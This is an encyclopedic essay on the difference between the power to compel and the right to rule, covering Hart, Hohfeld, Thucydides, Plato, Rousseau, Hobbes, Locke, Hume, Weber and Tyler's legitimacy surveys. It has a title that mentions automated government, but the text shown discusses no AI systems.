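# Force and Authority: The Power to Compel, the Right to Rule, and Government by Automated Systems

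## Power to compel and the right to rule

Political authority is the right of a person or institution to govern other people, which means making rules for them and, on most accounts, enforcing those rules. Power is the ability to make people comply. Most working governments have considerable power and also claim the right to rule, and in everyday speech "the authorities" can mean whoever is in charge, with or without that right. Political philosophers distinguish power from authority because a ruler can have either without the other. An army that seizes a city controls it but does not thereby gain the right to govern it, and a lawful government that has fled abroad may keep its right even when nobody at home can safely obey it. The distinction also applies to software that enforces rules, and to the proposals of late 2026 that advanced AI systems should govern.

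### The gunman and the tax inspector

The best-known illustration is the gunman in *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The gunman threatens to shoot a bank clerk unless the clerk hands over the money, which makes keeping the money a much worse option. If the clerk gives in, the gunman has coerced him and in that sense has power over him. But Hart was reluctant to say that the gunman "gave an order", because the phrase suggests a right to give orders, and the gunman has no such right over the clerk. He might well give an order to an accomplice. On Hart's account, a command in the full sense appeals to respect for authority and need not carry a threat.

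Hart mentions tax inspectors only in passing, but they are useful to compare with the gunman because the two cases are so similar. The inspector also wants money, and anyone who refuses faces penalties. To a reluctant taxpayer the two encounters may feel much alike. But the inspector applies a general rule. It covers everyone in the taxpayer's position, commonly including the legislators who passed it, and it stands from one year to the next, whereas the gunman's order "dies with the occasion".

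In a later chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart distinguished being obliged from having an obligation. The gunman's victim "was obliged" to hand over the money. This is mainly a statement about the victim's beliefs and motives: he expected serious harm and acted to avoid it. (The threat of a pinch would not oblige him, and perhaps neither would a threat that no one could reasonably take seriously.) It would be wrong to say that he "had an obligation" to hand over the money. Whether someone has an obligation does not depend on what anyone fears. A man with a duty to report for military service still has that obligation after he has escaped abroad or bribed the police, even though nothing will happen to him if he stays away and so nothing obliges him to report.

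Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin, who had defined a duty as the chance of suffering some evil for disobeying a sovereign's command. If Austin were right, saying that the man abroad has a duty but runs no risk would be a contradiction, and it plainly is not. Hart's deeper objection was that breaking a rule does more than make punishment likely, because it also gives others a reason that justifies the punishment. The clerk's refusal would make a shooting likely but could not justify it.

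Hart's positive account has held up less well. He held that obligations arise from social rules when there is serious pressure to conform, when people think the rules important to social life, and when the rules may demand what a person would rather not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes two problem cases. A lone vegetarian in a meat-eating society can sensibly speak of an obligation that no social practice supports. And people regularly urge mugging victims to hand over their wallets, which might satisfy Hart's conditions even though the victims have no duty to do so. Hart also thought that a legal duty binds morally only if there are sound moral reasons to comply with it. So the inspector has a legal right to demand the tax, but it remains open whether the state has any moral right to rule.

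Force is the capacity to make people comply, whether or not they have a duty to, through threats, physical constraint or control of their options. Coercion of the gunman's kind is force that works through a threat, whereas a locked gate stops people without threatening anyone. A ruler has de facto authority when people generally obey because enough of them, or enough officials, believe that the ruler has a right to rule. Legitimate authority is the actual right to rule. Force can order people's behaviour for a long time without either kind of authority. Mutual nuclear deterrence, for example, guided conduct throughout the Cold War, although neither side had authority over the other.

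### Three concepts and a speed limit

The phrase "a right to rule" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three concepts. These rest on a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld worked out in the 1910s, which *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* describes as hugely influential in both law and philosophy. Hohfeld noticed that the word "right" is used for several different relations between people. To see why this matters, suppose that a legislature lowers a highway speed limit from 65 to 55 mph, and someone then drives at 60 on an empty stretch.

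On the weakest concept, the state has a liberty to rule. It does no wrong in posting the speed limit, stopping the driver and fining her. In Hohfeld's terms, she has no claim against the state that it leave her alone. But she owes the state no duty to slow down when the legislature sets a limit, or to pull over when the patrol car appears. She must still not endanger other motorists, though she owed them that duty before the state posted the limit. One party may therefore enforce what the other may resist. *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, an essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, compares this to a boxing match, in which each boxer may punch the other and each may block or dodge.

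The liberty concept has trouble explaining the driver's fine. If she has a duty to pay it once the court has imposed it, then the state can create duties after all, though only duties to accept punishment. If she has no such duty, the theory conflicts with what officials believe, since no court thinks people are free to evade penalties if they can.

The second concept is a normative power, the ability to change what others may or must do by following some recognised procedure. A person who makes a promise, for example, gives herself a new duty by saying certain words. If the legislature has this power, its vote for a 55 mph limit gives the driver a duty to keep to that speed, even though she did nothing wrong by driving at 60 last week. She also has a second duty, not to obstruct the police who enforce the limit. Christopher Morris and William Edmundson defend a weaker version that keeps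 only the second duty. On their view, the driver does no wrong merely by exceeding the limit, but she does wrong if she tries to outrun the patrol car.

A government can have the power to impose duties without being at liberty to use it. In *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?*, Zhu (2012) imagines a democratic legislature that taxes cats slightly more heavily than dogs. The tax is mildly unjust, so the legislature ought not to have passed it. Yet the owners may still have a duty to pay, because the law was made through a procedure that treats citizens as equals.

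The third and strongest concept, a claim-right to rule, includes the first two and adds someone to whom the driver owes her obedience. Under this concept, she wrongs somebody by driving at 60 mph, even with no other car in sight. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, points out that she might owe obedience to the government or to her fellow citizens, in whose name the government acts. He thinks the first answer matters little, because people can have good reasons to comply (the fine, their religion, the plain wrongness of what the law forbids) without owing the government anything. He takes the second answer more seriously, but only where citizens have authorised their rulers democratically.

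### Reasons that come from the source

Both the normative power and the claim-right depend on content-independent reasons. Ordinarily, a reason to do something comes from its merits, as when we have reason to exercise because it is good for health. An authority's directive is a content-independent reason because it holds by virtue of who issued it, not what it requires. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when asked why, answers "Because I told you to." The child would still have to obey if the parent told her to eat her peas instead, but not if a stranger told her to go to bed. On Adams's definition, a command is a content-independent reason if replacing what it commands with something else changes neither whether the reason exists nor how much it weighs.

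An authority's directives bind regardless of their content, but only within the scope of that authority. If a manager tells an employee to do a job in an inefficient way, the employee should do it that way, but the manager has no authority to order a task that is dangerous or immoral.

A gunman's order comes close to being content-independent too. Whether he demands the money, the keys or the clerk's watch, the clerk has a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of handing it over. Content-independence alone therefore does not distinguish authority from force. They also differ in what the reason rests on, which is a parent's standing in one case and a gun in the other. The clerk also weighs the threat against what he is told to give up, and would refuse if the gunman demanded something he valued more than his life. An authority's directives, by contrast, are supposed to replace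 some of the subject's own weighing of reasons instead of adding one more reason to weigh. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls such directives pre-emptive.

Philosophers dispute whether laws give people reasons of this kind. A. John Simmons is the most prominent of the philosophical anarchists, who find no general duty to obey the law simply because it is the law. Flanigan (2019), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, asks a more modest question, whether the law gives people any content-independent moral reason at all. He argues that it does, and that such reasons very plausibly often add up to an obligation. Because a reason can exist and still be outweighed, someone could accept the first half of Flanigan's conclusion and reject the second.

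All of this concerns practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, as opposed to theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe she has a disease, and a sensible patient will usually take the treatment, but the doctor has no right to make her take it. Buchanan's examples are car mechanics and astronomers, who can be authoritative in their fields without having the right to wield power over anyone. A few philosophers have tried to explain practical authority in terms of theoretical authority by treating governments as experts on people's existing duties. On that view, the speed limit would be information about safe driving, and a driver who knew the road better than the legislature could disregard it.

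### What "legitimate" means

The word "legitimacy" causes confusion because it has both a descriptive and a normative use. In social science, following the German sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is rightful. Researchers can measure that belief through surveys and behaviour. In philosophy, a regime is legitimate if it is in fact justified in ruling, whatever people believe. Harvard Magazine's *Leadership without good judgment undermines government legitimacy* quotes Arthur Applbaum, a political theorist at Harvard, who takes legitimacy to mean "genuinely having the moral right to rule". Many social scientists therefore use "legitimate authority" for what philosophers call de facto authority.

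A government's perceived legitimacy can differ from its actual legitimacy in both directions. A dictatorship whose subjects have heard only its own propaganda might do very well in a survey asking whether they consider it legitimate. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has drawn attention to the reverse case, in which an oppressed minority denies the legitimacy of institutions because it rightly sees that the social order is unjust.

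Some theorists doubt that the line is so sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) cites David Beetham, for whom power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it, which requires more than their believing it legitimate. Rulers who break their own society's standards fail this test, but it does not help much where the rulers have shaped those standards. Buchanan argues that the descriptive use depends on the normative one, since a researcher who asks people whether their government is legitimate needs to know what they are affirming.

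Philosophers also disagree about what "legitimacy" means. Some use the word only for justified coercion. Buchanan, for example, calls a government legitimate if it is morally justified in making, applying and enforcing laws and in suppressing rivals who try to do the same. He treats whether anyone owes it obedience as a separate question, one of "authority". Others include a duty to obey in legitimacy itself. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defines a state's legitimacy as its right to be the "exclusive imposer of binding duties on its subjects". So when two philosophers call the same government legitimate, one may mean only that the police may fine a speeding driver, while the other may mean that the driver has a duty to slow down.

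Each definition has problems. Applbaum objects to including a duty to obey because it would rule out justified civil disobedience against a legitimate state by definition, when that should be a question for moral argument. Zhu replies that duties can be outweighed, so a person may have a real duty to obey a legitimate state and still have a stronger reason, on some occasion, to break the law. That seems right, and it answers most of Applbaum's objection. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen raises a different problem for the coercion-only definition in *On Legitimacy* (2013), on the same blog. If a legitimate state is one that may enforce all its laws, then either a legitimate state can never pass an unjust law, which is absurd, or every state is illegitimate, because every state passes some. Van der Vossen prefers a definition from Michael Huemer's work, on which a legitimate state may enforce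 at least some of its laws, so a state can have the right to rule and still do wrong.

### Power and right in four combinations

Norway in the Second World War had an example of every combination of the power to compel and the right to rule. An elected government ran the country until the German invasion of 9 April 1940. That evening Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party with no seats in parliament, declared himself head of government on the radio. He won little obedience, and the Germans dropped him after six days. They then installed their own commissioner, Josef Terboven, who had troops and police to enforce his decrees. The king and the cabinet left for London in June with a mandate from parliament and stayed until 1945. From there they ran much of Norway's merchant fleet but could not collect taxes in Oslo.

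| | Right to rule | No right to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | The elected government, before April 1940 | The German occupation under Terboven, 1940–45 |
| No power to compel | The government in exile in London, 1940–45 (within Norway) | Quisling's self-declared government, April 1940 |

The rows record facts and the columns record moral judgements, which people can contest. A philosophical anarchist would leave the first column empty. Buchanan would presumably accept the Germans' place in the table, but not because they were an occupying army. He argues that it begs the question to assume that no military occupation could be justified in wielding power. The government in exile raises a difficulty about legal right. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, held that a legal order must remain effective to stay valid, though effectiveness is not the reason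 it is valid. On his view, if the occupation had become permanent, the old constitution would have lapsed, and the London cabinet's legal title with it. Kelsen also observed that the law treats a failed revolution as high treason, and a Norwegian court convicted Quisling of treason in 1945.

A single government can also belong in more than one cell, because the question of right arises for particular laws and actions as well as for whole regimes. *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* gives the example of a police officer who arrests an escaped slave under the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had fled slavery in the United States. The officer had the power to make the arrest, and the law required him to make it. But even if the federal government of the 1850s had a right to rule overall, it is very hard to believe that citizens had a duty to let it enforce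 slavery.

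## Whether superior strength can create a right to rule

The table of Norwegian governments separates the power to compel from the right to rule. Not everyone has accepted this distinction. According to some of the oldest surviving arguments about politics, enough strength either gives a ruler the right to rule or makes the question of right pointless.

### The case for strength

The bluntest version comes from Athenian envoys on the Aegean island of Melos in 416 BC. Melos was a colony of Sparta, which was at war with Athens, but it had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides writes that Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,100 heavy infantry, and that the generals sent envoys to talk before attacking. He largely composed the dialogue himself.

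In Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue*, the Athenian envoys decline to argue that Athens earned its empire by defeating the Persians, or that Melos has wronged Athens, since nobody would believe them. They say that right comes into question only between equals in power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". In another translation, the standard of justice "depends on the equality of power to compel".

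The envoys say that right is beside the point and argue only from prudence, saying that the Melians would escape the worst by submitting and that Athens would profit by not having to destroy them. This claim is narrower than people often take it to be, because the envoys never say that strength gives Athens a right to rule Melos or that the Melians have a duty to submit. If the envoys are correct, the Melians would be foolish to fight but would do nothing wrong. At most, then, Athens has a liberty to rule, and the Melians have an equal liberty to resist.

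Later, when the Melians say that they trust in the gods, the envoys come closer to justifying themselves. They say that men, and probably gods too, rule wherever they can "by a necessary law of their nature", that Athens did not make this law, and that the Melians would act on it if they had the same power. Even if that is true, it shows only that the Athenians were no worse than other people would have been. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that what powerful men do, even if they all do it, "is seldom the rule of right".

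Since the envoys had ruled out talk of justice, the Melians appealed to Athenian interests. They argued that everyone benefits if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, and that Athens would need that protection itself if its empire fell. The envoys were content to take the risk. The Melians refused to submit, and surrendered after a siege and some treachery inside the city. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and later sent 500 colonists. When Athens itself surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC, its envoys' reasoning would have allowed it to ask for mercy but given it no claim to just treatment.

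Thrasymachus, a visiting teacher of rhetoric in Plato's *Republic*, goes further than the envoys, because he thinks subjects act justly when they obey. He defines the just as "nothing else than the advantage of the stronger". He uses "the stronger" to mean whoever governs, whether a tyrant, an aristocracy or a democratic majority. He argues that each government makes laws for its own benefit, declares it just to obey them, and punishes anyone who breaks them.

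Socrates objects that rulers sometimes mistakenly pass laws that harm their own interests. If justice requires obeying those laws, it sometimes requires what is bad for the stronger. Cleitophon, a bystander, suggests that justice is whatever the stronger believe is to their advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this and says instead that a ruler who errs is not, in the strict sense, a ruler, just as a doctor who misjudges a case is not, in that respect, a doctor. This answer damages his own position, because being a ruler would then depend on skill as well as strength. A general who has seized a city and governs it incompetently is still strong, but in the strict sense he would not be its ruler.

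Socrates builds on the comparison with doctors, arguing that ruling must serve the ruled just as medicine serves the patient's body and a ship's pilot serves the sailors. Thrasymachus replies that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own benefit and that of the sheep's owners. Socrates answers that the shepherd's art consists only of caring for the sheep, and that any profit comes from a separate art of earning wages. This answer is not very convincing, since a person can be good at ruling without using the skill for anyone else's benefit, and the shepherd comparison still describes the behavior of many rulers.

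But it does not show that such rulers have any right to rule. In the same speech Thrasymachus calls tyranny "the most consummate form of injustice", which makes little sense if whatever serves the stronger is just. He may be exposing how rulers habitually call whatever suits them "just" and their subjects believe them. That would help explain how governments acquire descriptive legitimacy, but it would not give any of them normative legitimacy.

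### Pirates and emperors

Thrasymachus also remarks that people despise burglars and kidnappers but call a man happy and blessed if he enslaves a whole city. About eight centuries later, Augustine made much the same observation in *The City of God*, but to condemn such conquerors. In his story, Alexander the Great asks a captured pirate what he means by keeping hostile possession of the sea. The pirate answers that he means the same as Alexander does by seizing the whole earth, and that people call him a robber because he has one small ship and call Alexander an emperor because he has a great fleet.

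Augustine agreed with the captured pirate who told Alexander the Great that he was called a robber for doing with one small ship what Alexander did with a great fleet. He wrote that a band of robbers also has a leader, a pact among its members and an agreed rule for dividing the loot. If it grows until it holds territory and subdues peoples, it is called a kingdom, "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity". Locke later complained too that great robbers punish little ones but are themselves rewarded with triumphs, because they are "too big for the weak hands of justice in this ...".

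The story can support a more cynical conclusion than Augustine's. Political Theology's *Piracy Politics and Proximate Justice* reports that Augustine probably took it from Cicero's dialogue *De re publica*, where Philus, who has agreed to argue against justice, tells it. Philus can use it to suggest that emperors are no better than pirates. Augustine's chapter opens with the condition "Justice being taken away", which implies that a kingdom with justice could be something other than a robbery. The article takes him to mean that justice is the only difference in kind between legitimate and illegitimate coercion. On either view, a larger fleet does not make coercion legitimate.

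Being well organised does not create a right to rule either. The pirate captain may have genuine authority over his crew, who have joined the pact, just as Hart's gunman could give an order to an accomplice, but he has none over the merchants he robs. Socrates similarly argues against Thrasymachus that bandits who wronged one another could accomplish nothing together, so even an unjust group needs some justice among its members. A conqueror's strength is usually the strength of many people acting together, and whatever binds them to him does not bind the people they conquer.

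### A right that ends when strength ends

The pirate's answer discredits one kind of ruler but does not quite show that strength can never create a right. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to show this in a short chapter on "the right of the strongest" in book I of *The Social Contract* (1762). He saw that rulers would want such a right because even the strongest man cannot stay master for good unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. Rousseau's argument that the strongest man cannot do this has five steps.

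1. Force is a physical power. To yield to it is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, and neither amounts to a duty.
2. Suppose, all the same, that force did create a right. Then anyone who overpowered the strongest would take over the right as well.
3. It would follow that people could disobey legitimately as soon as they could do it with impunity, and all that would matter is to become the strongest.
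4. But a right that perishes when force fails is no right. While force makes people obey, they have no need of a duty to obey, and once it stops making them, they have no duty.
5. So the word "right" adds nothing to "force", and here it means nothing at all.

Rousseau imagines a brigand surprising him at the edge of a wood. He has to hand over his purse, but he asks whether his conscience would require him to give it up even if he could keep it, since the brigand's pistol "is also a power". Rousseau answers the objection that all power comes from God by saying that all sickness does too, and nobody thinks this forbids calling the doctor.

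The fourth step needs care because many real rights depend on facts that can change. A minister's powers end with the term of office, and Kelsen held that a whole legal order loses its validity if it stops being effective. So a right could end when strength ends and still have been a right while it lasted. Rousseau's better point is that this supposed right never requires people to do anything they are not already forced to do. Hart's conscript who has escaped abroad still has a duty to report. The right of the strongest could not give him that duty, because it extends only as far as the ruler's threats.

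A defender of strength could amend the theory to say that whoever is strongest overall has a right to everyone's obedience, including that of the few people who could get away with disobeying. In this version, "right" does add something to "force". But the defender must then explain why one man's being the strongest gives a duty to another man who is out of his reach, and the first step of Rousseau's argument is still an objection. The natural explanation is that only the strongest can keep the peace. If so, the ruler's right depends on keeping the peace, and an equally strong ruler who brought only war would not have it.

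Rousseau's argument is mainly about the duty to obey. Someone could accept all of it and still agree with the Athenian envoys that the strong do no wrong by ruling.

### Promises made in fear

A conqueror can also base his claim to rule on the surrender of the defeated, which looks like a kind of agreement. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made that agreement central to his account of conquest in *Leviathan* (1651). Chapter 20 discusses a commonwealth "by acquisition", in which someone gains sovereign power by force. To avoid being killed, the vanquished man covenants to let the victor use his life and liberty as the victor pleases, on condition that he is kept alive and not locked up. Hobbes insists that the victor's right comes from this covenant and not from the victory.

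Hobbes's treatment of prisoners shows that he bases the right to rule on covenant rather than strength. A captive kept in chains has made no covenant and owes the victor nothing. He may break out, and may even kill his master, "justly". But a captive who has promised not to run away, and is trusted to walk about freely, has a duty to serve. If strength created the right, we would expect the chained man to have that duty instead, because the victor has far more control over him.

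Hobbes holds that the promise binds even though it was made under threat of death. He argues that people who set up a sovereign by agreement also act from fear, though they fear one another and not the man they choose, so if fear made covenants void, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey. He admits that promises extorted by threats do not always bind people who already live under a government, but he says that when they do not, it is because the law forbids what was promised, and so they had no right to promise it.

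Locke disagreed, writing that promises extorted by force without right "bind not at all". If a robber breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger point to seal deeds conveying his estate, the robber gets no title to it, and an unjust conqueror's title is no better. Someone who takes a horse by force ought to return it at once, and someone who takes a promise by force ought likewise to release the person who made it. It makes no difference that the victim spoke the words himself, just as it makes no difference if he hands a thief his purse. Locke also noted that a conqueror who appeals to the consent of the conquered concedes that he needs it.

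Hobbes is right that fear alone does not cancel a promise. A patient who agrees to an operation because she is afraid of dying still owes the surgeon the fee. She would owe nothing if the surgeon had got her signature by holding a scalpel to her neck, because the surgeon, who benefits from the agreement, would have caused her fear and had no right to. People who submit to a conqueror are more like the patient who was threatened, while people who choose a sovereign out of fear of one another are more like the patient who was afraid of dying from her illness.

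Hobbes could answer that the conqueror wrongs nobody by threatening to kill, because in the state of nature, before there is a government, "nothing can be unjust" (chapter 13). The dispute is therefore less about fear than about whether people can wrong one another where no common power exists to judge between them. Locke agreed that independent states are in a state of nature towards each other, but he thought that a law of nature still applied there. Anyone who believes that the Athenians wronged the Melians has to agree with Locke that states in that condition can wrong each other.

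Hobbes also stretches the idea of a covenant to people who cannot have made one. He says an infant owes obedience to its mother because we may suppose that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy them. But if merely being in someone's power counts as a promise, then the promise adds nothing to the power, and Rousseau's objection applies again. The captive in chains would also have a duty to obey, which Hobbes denies.

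Locke argued that even a conqueror in a just war gains little power. He has absolute power over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war against him, because they have forfeited their lives. He has no power over the people who fought alongside him, over inhabitants who stayed out of the war, or over anyone's children. He may take goods as reparation, but not the shares that belong to wives and children. The damage can hardly amount to the value of the country, because an army might destroy a year or two of harvests, rarely as many as five, whereas the land would go on producing for ever. Locke thought that conquest no more sets up a government than knocking down a house builds a new one in its place. The conquered and their descendants may throw off a government that force imposed on them, until they freely consent to one.

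The power over lives is the weakest part of this account. Rousseau rejected it, arguing that soldiers who lay down their arms stop being enemies and become "once more merely men", whom nobody has a right to kill. So a victor who spares a prisoner in return for obedience is bargaining with a life he had no right to take. In Rousseau's view, such a bargain does not even end the war between them, and the prisoner has to obey only as far as the victor can make him.

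Few governments could pass Locke's test, and Hobbes had already noticed how badly most of them began. Pomona College's *Commonwealth by acquisition* (2013), a seminar handout, sets chapter 20 of *Leviathan* beside a passage from the end of the book in which Hobbes advises kings not to rest their right on the justice of the war that first won them power. If the right of English kings depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, he argues, there would perhaps be no duty of obedience anywhere, because hardly any state has origins that anyone could honestly defend. Rulers who defend the original conquest also implicitly defend every later rebellion that succeeds. Hobbes would have them rely on possession instead. But a successful rebel also has possession, so this is a much better argument for not questioning how a government began than for a right to rule. Modern consent theorists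 face the same difficulty about origins.

### Irresistible power

In chapter 20, Hobbes denies that victory gives anyone a right to rule. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he seems to say the opposite. He argues that God's right to rule over human beings comes from "irresistible power", not from any obedience they owe him out of gratitude for creating them.

Hobbes's argument begins in the state of nature, where everyone has a right to everything, including a right to reign over everyone else. Nobody was strong enough to enforce that right, so people gave it up for their own safety and set up a sovereign by consent. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended himself and everyone else as he saw fit. Hobbes concludes that dominion belongs by nature to anyone whose power is irresistible, and therefore to God. He finds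 the same doctrine in the Book of Job. When the innocent Job complains of his sufferings, God asks where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and does not accuse him of any sin.

This reasoning applies to any irresistible ruler, not only to God. Hobbes imagines a man in that position, refers to such rulers in the plural, and says that God rules because he is omnipotent, not because he is "Creator and gracious". When John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, attacked the doctrine, Hobbes replied in *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall* that it is "a more noble tenure" for a king to hold his kingdom from his own power than from the gratitude or gift of the people he punishes.

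Hobbes's argument in chapter 31 does not apply to human rulers because none of them is irresistible. In chapter 13 he says that the weakest person has strength enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. The modern study *Hobbes's Necessity, Theology and Natural Laws* describes the sovereign as merely a human being, or a group of them, with a "modicum of physical power". Unlike God, human rulers therefore need covenants. If someone did become irresistible, the chapter 31 argument would apply to that ruler too, whether kind or cruel.

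By the right of nature, Hobbes means each man's liberty to use his own power to preserve himself. An irresistible ruler therefore acquires no new right. He only keeps a liberty that everyone once had and that others had reason to give up. But a liberty does not put anybody else under a duty, just as one boxer's liberty to throw punches does not oblige the other to take them. If the people he rules have promised the ruler nothing, they still have the same liberty and may resist him, hopeless as that may be.

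Hobbes comes close to admitting this in the same chapter. He says that God's power extends to animals, plants and stones, but that this is a kingdom only in a metaphorical sense. To reign, properly speaking, is to govern people by commands, promises of reward and threats of punishment. Atheists recognise no command as God's, so they are his enemies rather than his subjects. God may do as he likes with them, but even irresistible power has not made them subjects, which puts them in much the same position as the captive in chains.

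Hobbes went further in *De Cive* (1642), where he wrote that human beings have an obligation to obey God because of their weakness. Bramhall called it absurd and dishonourable to base obedience on weakness, "because we cannot help it", when people owe God their existence. Hobbes complained that Bramhall had misread the Latin, which referred to the "necessity of our submission". But Rousseau said that force produces necessity, and Hart's bank clerk also acted under it. Necessity explains why people are obliged to give in, but it doesn't explain why they would have an obligation to do so. *Hobbes's Necessity, Theology and Natural Laws* compares a purely natural obligation of this kind to the obligation a lamb might have to run for its life.

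Locke, by contrast, thought that even unlimited power does not settle what its holder may do. He wrote that promises are so binding that "omnipotency itself can be tied by them". If he is right, a ruler whom no one could resist could still wrong his subjects by breaking a promise to them.

Part of Rousseau's argument does not apply to irresistible power. He relied on strength changing hands, so that the right would pass from one winner to the next, and irresistible power never changes hands. His first step still applies. Even an irresistible ruler's laws can be broken, as believers think people break God's laws every day. A woman who breaks one and suffers for it has been imprudent, but to show that she has also done wrong, Hobbes would need some reason for obeying the ruler besides what the ruler can do to her.

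## How power and the belief in a right support each other

Strength alone does not give a ruler a right to rule, but people easily confuse the two because they often occur together. A ruler gains power when people believe he has a right to rule, and he may eventually lose that right if he loses all power.

### Why rulers depend on opinion

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), wondered how a few people govern so many. Since force is "always on the side of the governed", he concluded, rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead the soldiers who did it for him, his Mamluks or his Praetorian Guard, "like men, by their opinion".

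Hume thought that fear, self-interest and affection could strengthen a government but not start one. Guards may obey because they are afraid or because the ruler pays them, but he argued that both motives presuppose that the ruler already has some authority. One man can physically overpower only a few others, so nobody has much reason to fear him unless other people will act on his orders. Nor would many people look to him for rewards unless he held office or seemed likely to.

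The Praetorians' history partly supports him. In AD 193 they murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, a rich senator who promised each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. When the general Septimius Severus marched on Rome, the guards abandoned Julianus, who had reigned for about nine weeks.

Hume's term "opinion" covers the belief that a government is useful and beliefs about rights to property, as well as the belief that a ruler has a right to power. He also allowed that a ruler's power may depend on the "presumed opinion of others", so a guard might obey only because he expects the other guards to obey. In principle, every guard could privately despise the ruler and still serve him out of fear of the rest. Hume's argument therefore shows that a ruler needs many people to cooperate, but not that they must think he has a right to rule.

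Still, a government that relies on such guesses about other people can fall quickly. On 21 December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest jeered the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a televised speech, and the next day the army changed sides.

Hume also noticed that power produces belief. People become attached to old governments, he wrote, and "antiquity always begets the opinion of right". If a family seizes a throne and keeps it for several generations, its subjects may come to sincerely believe the throne belongs to it, which makes the family harder to remove. Their belief gives the family only descriptive legitimacy, since people can also grow used to an unjust dynasty.

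Max Weber, the sociologist behind the descriptive use of "legitimacy", sorted beliefs in a right to rule into three types. Under traditional rule, people obey a king or a patriarch because they regard long-standing custom as sacred. Under charismatic rule, they follow a prophet or war hero who seems to have extraordinary gifts. Under legal rule, they obey whoever holds an office under properly enacted rules, which is why a taxpayer pays an inspector she has never met. Most real governments mix the three. Rulers of each type might lose power in different ways. A prophet may lose his followers if his miracles stop, while a tax inspector can keep his authority without any special gifts as long as he stays within the rules of his office.

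Weber did not think every subject had to hold such a belief. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he allowed that a ruler and his staff might share so strong an interest against helpless subjects that they could stop claiming legitimacy in front of them. Even then, he thought, the basis on which the staff accepted the ruler would matter. Hume made a similar point about the Praetorians.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt went further in *On Violence* (1970), arguing that violence can destroy power but can never create it. She used the words differently, with "power" meaning people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group stays together, and "violence" meaning the use of weapons and other instruments to multiply one's strength. Soldiers with machine guns can scatter a crowd that was about to take over a city and force its members to obey, but they cannot make those people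 willing partners in running the city.

Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power is partly true by definition, because power in her sense requires willing cooperation, and nobody would call cooperation at gunpoint willing. As a claim about history it needs qualifying, because rule that began in violence has often won real support later. William the Conqueror subdued the English by force, for example, and their descendants fought for his successors. Arendt could answer that the later support created the power and the conquest only gave that support time to grow. That is a fair answer, but it means conquest can still lead to power, so her claim offers less comfort to people who have just been conquered.

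### Surveys of why people obey

Hume offered examples but no measurements. The American psychologist Tom Tyler tried to measure how much belief in legitimacy matters to ordinary people. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and asked what they thought of the city's police and courts, what contact they had had with either in the past year, and how far they complied with the law. A year later the interviewers questioned 804 of them again, chosen at random, so that Tyler could check whether people whose views of the authorities had changed had also changed their behaviour.

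Tyler found that people were more likely to comply with legal authorities they thought were legitimate. That belief depended on whether they thought the authorities used fair procedures. People cared less about winning than about dealing with honest, neutral officials who let them speak and treated them with respect. *Obeying the Law in America* ranks people's own sense of right and wrong as the strongest influence on compliance, with legitimacy second and the risk of punishment last.

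Believing that the authorities are legitimate is fairly weakly correlated with complying with the law. The correlation averages 0.14 across 55 samples, with about 72,000 people in total, from studies dated 1990 to early 2018. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so differences in belief account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in compliance. In the seven samples that followed people over time, the correlation is somewhat higher, at about 0.2. Perceived legitimacy is much more strongly correlated with perceived fairness, at 0.47.

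Researchers also dispute whether these correlations show cause and effect. Someone brought up to respect rules may both think well of the police and drive slowly. Someone who often breaks the law probably has more unpleasant encounters with officers, and may think less of them as a result. Interviewing the same people twice helps show which change came first, but something else in their lives may have caused both changes. Most of the later studies interviewed people only once.

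In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the widespread view that research had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more willing to obey the law and so reduces crime. They reached a similar conclusion after reviewing newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). In *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (2019), Thacher accepts that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the authorities as legitimate, but he finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve the public's cooperation.

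This dispute does little to weaken Hume's argument, which depends mainly on the beliefs of soldiers and officials, because a government that can survive widespread speeding may not survive a mutiny. These surveys were not designed to study soldiers and officials. Tyler asked members of the public about their own compliance, and none of them was deciding whether the police should keep taking orders from the mayor.

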